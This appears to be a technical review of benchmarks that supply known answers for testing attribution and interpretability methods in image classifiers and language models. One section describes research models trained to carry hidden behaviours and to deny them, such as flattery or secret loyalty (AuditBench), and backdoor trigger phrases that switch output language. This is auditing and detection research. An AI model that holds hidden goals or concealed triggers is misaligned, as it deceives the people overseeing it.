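The unpredictable version has extra channels that respond to any colour outside the design and feed into the count through random connections. It imitates a trained network's response to an unfamiliar image, such as a photograph with half its pixels blanked out. Insertion's agreement with the designed answer then falls to 0.02. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of this reaction, so 0.02 is not an estimate for ordinary classifiers. But even without the reaction, Insertion reached only 0.42, which is poor for a score meant to identify the better method.

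Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and their tests do not cover transformers.

### Measured answers and hidden shapes

Two benchmarks from 2026 return to trained networks. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure what influences the network instead of what determines the label. They extend FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The importance of part $j$ is the drop in the network's output when the part disappears and the background behind it becomes visible:

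$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\text{ without part }j).$$

The network was trained on images that include birds with missing parts, so removing a part doesn't produce an unfamiliar input, which was the problem that spoiled Insertion. There is no equally clean way to remove a particle from a jet. The answer is also valid for an inaccurate network, because it describes what the network does, whether or not that is correct.

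But $g_j$ is the occlusion score of a whole part, with occlusion's usual weakness: two redundant parts both get zero, and a method that divides the credit between them looks wrong. The version for tables of numbers has a different bias. Each input there takes one of 101 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and "removing" it means lowering it by one step, so

$$g_j\approx\frac{1}{100}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

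This is the plain gradient up to a constant factor, so correct integrated-gradients scores could lose marks.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) hide a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, in a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position are random. All six classes share the same backgrounds, and the test images use different ones from the training images. Four networks, two of them fairly recent designs, reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues conclude that the background cannot help a network identify the class, and they use the shape's pixels as the correct answer for attribution.

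The design rules out background cues such as the trees behind a bird, but it does not establish that a network uses the whole shape, because corners alone may distinguish a square from a circle. A network must also use some background pixels to tell an empty square from a filled one, since the inside of an empty square is background. An attribution that credited these pixels would be correct but would receive a lower score.

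Domeniconi and colleagues used the shapes mainly to compare scores that need no known answer. Average Drop, a widely used score, measures how much the network's confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of an image are kept. It agreed least with the known answers on the shapes and FunnyBirds. On ordinary photographs, an uninformative map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere also scored about as well as real attribution methods.

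The paper's own score, ARCC, agreed best with the ground truth on the shapes. It combines a removal test with rewards for stable and compact maps. The reward for compactness probably helps when the correct answer is a small shape. On FunnyBirds, ARCC did no better than the removal test alone.

### Does a network learn the feature that someone planted?

Most of these benchmarks make a feature predictive and work only if the network learns it, which does not always happen. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a 2020 benchmark in which dogs and birds always appeared in front of different backgrounds. Its designers had found that the background alone was enough for high accuracy, and concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate with the animal alone, so high accuracy on the background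 did not justify the designers' conclusion.

Zhang and colleagues give another example, in which a network trained on two images, each with an object in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, learned only the object near the edge. It still classified both images correctly when they contained only that object, but only one of the two when they contained only the central one. The example shows that a network can ignore a planted feature, but with just two images it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

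The benchmarks differ in how well they ensure that the network uses the intended features. Networks with hand-set weights need no check. For trained networks, the corrupted labels of Zhou and colleagues give the strongest guarantee, because a network can't reach high accuracy without using something in the altered region, though it may not use all of it. SMERF's check on every kind of image is also strong, but it is practical only because there are 12 kinds.

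### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features tend to be simple and conspicuous, which could make attribution methods look better than they are. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had the watermark. In a second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it did not predict the animal. A third had no watermarks.

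The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. Networks trained on the second set scored 0.89 in both cases. If attributions show what a network uses, the watermark should receive much higher attribution in the first group.

The watermarked area received only slightly more attribution when the watermark had been informative in training. In all groups, this area received about twice as much attribution per pixel as the image average. Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar maps.

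The attribution methods gave the watermark even more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the others. This was not necessarily a mistake, because the watermark did affect those networks' output. Their AUC dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photographs had watermarks. The comparison between informative and uninformative watermarks is therefore stronger evidence against the methods.

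Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But both LRP (with the epsilon rule) and a gradient-based Shapley method now gave the watermarked area less credit than the same area without a watermark. For LRP, this fits its implicit baseline of zero, because bright pixels, usually far from zero, are close to it under the reversed code.

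A method could pass a test with a planted watermark merely because it highlights bright lettering. It might still miss a natural cue, such as the texture of fur, or a faint artefact that nobody knows about. Zhou and colleagues varied how visible their alterations were and found that the Shapley method gave more credit to larger watermarks. A user looking for hidden flaws would need a method that also works on faint ones.

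Success on these benchmarks may not carry over to real images. Yang and Kim write that there is "no guarantee" that a method that does well on BAM will be correct on real images, but that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues describe SMERF's results as roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on performance in more realistic settings. They have some evidence for this, because every method's worst result fell far below the threshold, even under the simple rules, when they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

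The reply is persuasive when the cause of a failure would also exist in natural images, as when a method draws the same map for two networks that use different features. It is weaker when the failure depends on the benchmark's own definition of a correct answer, as in SMERF's rule with the letter. The benchmarks also can't be ordered from easy to hard. The plain gradient was one of the two best methods at avoiding false positives in BAM, yet it failed SMERF's simplest rules. GradCAM also did well in BAM, but its performance fell sharply under SMERF's complex rules. These results don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks measure different things, but they show that a ranking from one planted test need not hold even in another.

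Instead of relying on a general ranking of attribution methods, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their method before using it to explain a network. They would train a second network that is certain to use a known feature and check that the method finds it. The watermark results suggest adding a third network, trained on images where the same feature is present but uninformative. If the method highlights the feature equally in the second and third networks, the developers cannot use it to determine whether their own network relies on that feature.

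## What can serve as ground truth in a language model?

Researchers can plant a word in training text much as they plant a watermark in a photograph. In a watermark test, the inputs are pixels and the output is one class score, but neither choice is obvious for a language model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists tokens, sentences, whole documents and system prompts among the units that an attribution could score. The output to explain could be the next token's score, the probability of a whole answer, or whether the answer is correct.

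These choices change which attribution is correct. For example, a model should continue the standard test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The words "gave an apple to" probably raise the score of every name, so they matter if the output is the score of "Mary", but much less if it is the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John".

### Why text has no $\tau_{21}$

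N-subjettiness is useful because one formula indicates the same thing in every jet. The closest equivalent in a film review might be the number of positive words, but a phrase like "not good" makes that count misleading. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) points to classifiers that largely ignored a review's text when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", but the 3 means little without the words after it. No one has a nearly complete list of candidate features for text like the one the energy flow polynomials give physicists for jets.

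Attribution is also harder to check in long answers, because each new token depends on the tokens before it. A word in the prompt can affect a sentence indirectly by changing an earlier one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of attribution in open-ended generation "inherently ill-posed". For biographies written from tables of facts, it matches the text of each sentence against the facts and uses the matches in place of ground truth. A match shows where a sentence could have come from, but the model may have learned the fact in training and not taken it from the table.

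Arithmetic and formal grammar come closest to providing ground truth, because people have written down correct procedures for them. The usual way to add 17 and 25 is to add 7 and 5, write 2 and carry 1. A string of brackets can be checked by keeping a count of open brackets, which must never fall below zero and must end at zero. But a model can reach the right answer in another way. It could estimate that the sum is about 40 and separately work out that the last digit is 2, or cancel neighbouring pairs of brackets until none are left.

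Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for the carried 1 in a language model doing addition, as part of *MIB*, a benchmark of methods for examining the internals of language models. They used interchange interventions, which run a model on one input while replacing some of its internal numbers with their values from another input. If those numbers store the carry, replacing them during 17 + 25 with their values from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

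The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answers 96% of the benchmark's additions correctly. On those additions, the best search method produced the predicted answer only 65% of the time, even at the most favourable layer. In the smaller Gemma 2, no method exceeded 44%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. Knowing the right algorithm was not enough to tell whether the models have no carry variable or store it in a form that these methods can't read.

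Researchers have therefore turned to substitutes, each of which fixes a different part of the answer:

| Substitute | Known by construction | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut words planted in training text | Which words determine the label | Whether the network uses all of them |
| Transformers compiled from a program | Every step and every weight | Whether trained networks work in a similar way |
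| Small transformers trained to follow a circuit | Which parts carry out which step | How each part does it |
| Models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour | The behaviour and the texts that taught it | Where and how the network produces it |
| Benchmarks scored by interventions | The changes made to the network | The correct answer |

### Shortcut words in text

Bastings and colleagues copied some of the film reviews and Wikipedia comments in their training sets, inserted made-up tokens into the copies, and labelled each copy according to its tokens. Adding the copies made the training sets 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another token is present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determines the label.

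Two classifiers trained on texts with planted shortcut tokens, an LSTM (a recurrent network) and BERT (a transformer from 2018), each correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts containing a shortcut. Networks trained on the original data got 50%, so the classifiers trained with shortcuts must have used the planted tokens.

An attribution method should then rank these tokens first. Precision is the share of the one or two planted tokens that the method ranks in the top one or two places. The table gives the lowest and highest precision across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. LIME, in the last row, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for many copies of the text, each with random tokens masked.

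| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the components | 0.20–0.60 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients from a placeholder token | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |
| LIME with 3,000 masked copies | 0.66–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradient but combine its components differently. A network represents each token as a long vector, so the gradient has many components per token, and averaging them lets positive and negative ones cancel. The choice of how to combine them separated the best method for BERT from one of the worst.

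Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. This may be because BERT normalises the size of each token's vector before the first layer. If the attribution starts before that step, rescaling a vector leaves the output unchanged, and gradient times input is then close to zero for every token, however important. Rescaling a jet's energy shares had a similar effect on $e_2$. The explanation would also fit the results for integrated gradients from a zero baseline, which had the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases.

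On the LSTM, the length of the gradient had a precision of 0.50 to 0.56 for every two-token shortcut, about what a method would get by always finding one token and missing the other. That result could be correct if the network ignored the second token, because every test text contained a complete shortcut and the network would still have labelled it correctly. Bastings and colleagues put lone tokens into some training texts to discourage the network from relying on one token, but high accuracy on complete shortcuts does not show that it used both. Other methods found both tokens more often in the same networks, so the gradient is the more likely source of the error.

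### Transformers with a known circuit

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) removes the doubt about what the network uses by compiling a short program into its weights. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on single positions into small feed-forward networks and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output.

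One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 at each x and a 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over the positions so far. The compiled model uses 14 numbers per position, of which 12 encode the input, one stores the x marker and one stores the answer.

Here the correct attribution is well defined. If removing a token means replacing it with a letter other than x, each x contributes ¼ to the last answer and the other letters contribute nothing. Occlusion and Shapley values agree because the output is a plain sum over tokens. Lindner and colleagues also compiled programs that sort numbers and check brackets.

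Compiled models look unlike trained ones, however. Most of their weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out. Gupta and colleagues instead trained small transformers to follow a known circuit, meaning the parts of a network that carry out a task and the links between them. Training enforces two conditions through interchange interventions:

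1. If the part assigned to a step of the program receives its values from another input, the output must change as the program predicts.
2. If any other part receives values from another input, the output must stay the same.

An earlier training method imposed only the first condition, and parts outside the circuit still affected the output. When training imposed both conditions, the main 16 models met them on all validation examples. The full collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on the sentence about Mary and John.

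The ground truth is less certain than in a compiled model. Replacing parts outside the circuit with their average values had no effect, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues note that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero an unreliable replacement value.

The benchmark still distinguished between methods that earlier tests could not tell apart. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, recovered the circuits better than a method that learns which parts to mask ($p\approx0.0004$). Attribution patching, which uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing a connection, did poorly, but with integrated gradients it was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Sixteen models are too few to establish that these two methods are equally good, although Gupta and colleagues interpret the result that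 way.

Two successors appeared in 2026. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* annotates 163 components in 84 such circuits to test whether language models can explain what each component does. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds more models and tasks, because InterpBench has too few to train a method that learns to locate circuits. It also reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

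### Models with a hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning can give a much larger model a known behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. A second language model then investigated each one with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

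The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many varied texts without using the network's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

This does not show that the features were wrong. The score also depends on how well the investigator uses a tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that surfaced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. The answer key is also limited to the behaviour, so it can't be used to check which parts of the network an attribution should highlight.

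A trigger phrase provides a more specific ground truth. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continue an English prompt in French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. It looks for features that respond to the phrase, then tests whether they control the switch in language.

In layer 15 of the larger model, some features in the attention output responded to every French trigger and to none of the control texts. Adding such features to ordinary prompts, however, produced French at most 2% of the time. Adding residual-stream features from the same layer produced French up to 89% of the time, and removing a set of them lowered the share of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

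The last layer provides a direct test of attribution. A gradient method marked the features there as drivers of the French output, but adding them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing them left the rate about the same (71% before and 77% after). Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that is already determined. The gradient scores may still be correct about small changes, since other features could carry the same information after the marked ones are removed. But the scores would have been a poor guide to which features to remove to reduce French output.

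Planted behaviours also provide ground truth for training-data attribution, which scores training texts instead of inputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes models on invented facts, so a model can only have learned a fact from the documents that state it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) plants a trigger that works only under a certain condition. Its results depended heavily on which output the method explained. A gradient-based method had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.872 when it explained the score of the answer, but 0.481 when it explained the training loss. Removing the 10% of training examples that the better version ranked highest cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

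### Scoring by intervention

MIB mostly does without an answer key. To score a proposed circuit $\mathcal C$, Mueller and colleagues replace everything outside it with values from another input and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of two answers, $\mathcal N$ is the full network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every part replaced. A value of $f=1$ means the circuit behaves like the full network. The final score is the average of $|1-f|$ over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

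For the task with Mary and John, they also trained a small InterpBench-style model with a known circuit. The table compares the two kinds of score for the same task:

| Method | Distance in GPT-2 (0 is best) | AUC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Replacing each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
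| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The method with the best intervention score did worse than chance at finding the known circuit. In GPT-2, attribution patching with average values looks ten times worse than the version with values from another input, yet it recovered the known circuit in the small model slightly better. The two columns come from different models, so the methods may perform differently on each. Calculating the distance in the small model too would show whether a good intervention score indicates that a method has found the true circuit.

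The other half of MIB tests whether methods can find a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, replacing this variable in Llama 3.1 on grade-school science questions had the predicted effect in 74% of cases with directions trained for the purpose, 69% with selected individual neurons and 55% with selected sparse-autoencoder features. A high score is good evidence that the method found the variable, because the model responded as predicted, but a low score is ambiguous, as with the carried 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. Such methods can find variables stored in more complicated ways, but a flexible enough method might also construct a variable that the model never computes.

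Recent work on input attribution also relies on removal. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) deletes tokens from prompts to Llama 3.1 and reports that its method is the most faithful on three datasets. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tracks influence through the model's intermediate text. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters, its method beat attributions that ignore this text in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. Neither result shows that the highlighted tokens are the right ones, because both papers assume that removing important tokens should lower the probability of the original answer.

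*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that an attribution method can score higher simply because its attributions remove less of the prompt. Comparing methods with the same amount of text retained removes this advantage, but prompts with missing words are still unfamiliar to the model.

### Features in untrained language models

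Sparse autoencoders have their own standard score. A language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, then uses only that description to judge which marked tokens in other texts belong to the feature. The feature's score is the AUC of these judgements. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated this score for the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for copies with random weights.

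The trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings, and their curves overlapped in the largest model. The score is still meaningful, because it fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared. It measures whether a feature is easy to describe. For example, one feature in a random network responded to the word "small", and a description in terms of size fits it well even though the layers that produced it were not trained.

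Heap and colleagues did separate the trained networks from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained networks the spread grew from layer to layer, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders learn something from training, but they don't claim that the autoencoders learn nothing from it.

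This is the language-model version of the control that Mokhtar and colleagues used for ParticleNet, and it doesn't require a list of observables. Several other controls from jet studies can also be used with language models. Random circuits in MIB serve the same purpose as the random subspaces that Neeraj and Sarkar erased from the Particle Transformer. Training several copies of a model from different starting weights shows which scores depend on those weights.

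Negative controls can also be built for language models. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* includes training examples that contain the trigger but not the behaviour. A method based on the similarity of internal representations wrongly selected 21% of these harmless examples, compared with 10% for random selection and 0.1% for the best gradient method. Without these examples, a method that only detected the trigger phrase could have looked successful. Exact symmetries are harder to reproduce, because even swapping one name for another can change what information the model has about the person.

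### How far do small models stand in for large ones?

Gupta and colleagues defend their small models as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that can't recover a circuit in them will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This argument is convincing when the failure comes from the method's definition, as when occlusion gives redundant inputs no credit. Small models are also the only ones in which anyone can check an intervention score against a complete answer.

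But a small model can itself cause a method to fail. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models to meet both conditions perfectly, and suggest these gradients as a reason for attribution patching's poor results. In MIB, attribution patching tied for the best distance, 0.01, on Llama 3.1 for the sentence about Mary and John. That doesn't prove that it found the true circuit, but it makes the failure in small models a poor reason to dismiss the method.

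Success in a small model is even weaker evidence. Each InterpBench model performs one task and has few features, so Gupta and colleagues did not try sparse autoencoders on them. Conclusions can also change with model size. Heap and colleagues found that random networks had relatively low description scores in the smallest Pythia models, so the score seemed to detect training, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed in the larger models. Antoun and colleagues found that the French and German triggers shared no features in the 1-billion-parameter model but shared some in 13 of 27 eligible layers of the 8-billion-parameter model.

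Small constructed models are therefore best for finding errors in a method, and fine-tuned large models are best for checking whether it still works at scale. For attribution on prompts, the counterpart of the uninformative watermark is a second copy of the large model that is trained on the trigger phrase equally often but never learns to switch languages. A sound method should highlight the phrase less in that copy than in the first.
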